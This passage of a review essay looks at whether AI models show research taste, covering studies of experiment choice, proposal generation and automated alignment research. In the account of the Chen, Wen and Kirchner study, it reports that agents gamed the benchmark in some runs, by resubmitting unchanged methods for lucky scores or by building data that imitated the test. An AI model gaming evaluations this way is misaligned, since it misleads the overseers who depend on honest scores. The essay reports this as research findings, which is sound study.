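A better test would use 100 unpublished variants, with a fresh batch for each new generation of models. If scores rose, the improvement could not have come from people discussing those particular puzzles.

### Can models choose good experiments?

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, tested research judgment more directly. Six models each read seven papers on language processing released in August and September 2026. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments, once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies. It also set a threshold for each result, estimated the chance of reaching it, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Another system then tried to run every experiment, whatever its rank, and three models judged the results.

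The models proposed 415 experiments. The judges rated 194 of them (47%) sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those (18% of the total) also went beyond the original paper in a way that was not obvious. The models' own first choice was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the first experiment each model wrote down would have done about as well (the difference was 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 15), so the result is not clear evidence of taste.

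The models tended to write down obvious experiments first and then to rank them highly. To score their forecasts, Kanke used the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the result reached the threshold and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The models scored 0.192, an improvement on the 0.240 from always predicting the usual success rate. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the descriptions of the experiments, did about as well. The model that had designed the experiments showed no measurable extra feel for how they would turn out.

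Models made all these judgments, and two of the three judges were among the six models being tested. The judges favoured obvious experiments too, so they may have undervalued an unusual first choice. Kanke had no human researchers for comparison, and people might also do little better than their first idea. In the TASTE study, experienced researchers judging other people's proposals agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance.

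### Imitating a field and choosing well

*IdeaTaste* judges models' research proposals against the choices of human researchers. It gave six models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them, and compared these with papers published from January to August 2026. The study defined the human level as how closely the 2026 papers resembled one another. The proposals reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. The models often found the problems that researchers went on to study, but seldom the concrete approaches those researchers took.

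Part of the gap may come from the study's design, because people who published in August 2026 could read papers from earlier that year and the models could not. The human level was also low, since the 2026 papers matched one another on only about 11 to 14% of the features compared, after weighting for rarity.

Models do better when someone gives them the research question. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write proposals that anticipate later papers, giving them the research question from a real paper and some of the earlier work it cited. Graduate students compared 60 of the resulting proposals with proposals based on the published papers. They preferred the model's proposal in 25 cases and the other in 25, with 10 ties. But the model did not have to choose the question, which is a large part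 of research taste.

A model can match a field's choices without choosing well. Suppose 20 of 100 possible projects would succeed, and researchers pursue 30 projects, of which 12 succeed. A model that copied their choices exactly would also succeed only 40% of the time. Another model might pick all 20 good projects and 10 bad ones that the researchers had avoided. It would match only 12 of the researchers' 30 choices, but 20 of its own 30 projects, or 67%, would succeed. Readers could not see this advantage in the published record, because nobody had tried the 8 good projects that the researchers missed.

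Some tests of taste measure little except what a field rewards. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores models on how well they reproduce an index of a paper's value. Citations make up 29.5% of the index, journal prestige 15.3%, and the team's size and international spread 10.1%, so a model could score well by learning which papers become popular.

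*IdeaTaste* asked experts to review proposals without knowing who had written them. The experts rated the models' proposals below the 2026 papers, especially on their chance of success, and gave the lowest ratings to proposals that shared no idea with any human paper. This suggests that the models' unusual ideas were mostly weak rather than neglected opportunities. The evidence is partial, because the experts may share their field's blind spots and nobody carried out the proposals.

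### Problems with an answer that anyone can check

Machines have done much better where a test can check whether they are right. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten faults in small language models, such as deception and flattering the user. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them and saw one another's scores.

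For each of three to five benchmarks (standard tests), the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(*score* − *baseline*) / (1 − *baseline*)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on another test that the agents had never seen.

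For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from the human ideas did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's general abilities, and a second attempt might have fixed that. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts. If every method achieved 50% of the possible improvement, and chance made scores vary by a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 150 would score about 63%. The work was done at Anthropic, which adds that it did not test whether the improvements survive extensive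 further training on other tasks.

The agents' success depended on tests that people had chosen. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, their methods did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which agents cheated, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, or by building training data that imitated the benchmark.

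The economist Herbert Simon argued in reply to Polanyi that solving a problem takes only a way to generate candidates and a test that recognizes a solution. The agents had both. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) respond in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* that a test moves tacit knowledge elsewhere but does not remove it, because nobody can state what guides a trained network towards promising candidates. Two of them work for a company that sells a memory system the paper builds on, but this point does not depend on the product. An office could use such a network successfully and still be unable to write a manual explaining how to find promising candidates.

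Many alignment problems have no such test. Chen and colleagues contrast their ten faults with finding out what a model knows but does not reveal. On that problem, an automated researcher could make a mistake that its human supervisors also miss. They suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that pass them, and people then refine the results. Experienced researchers would then spend more time deciding what to measure.
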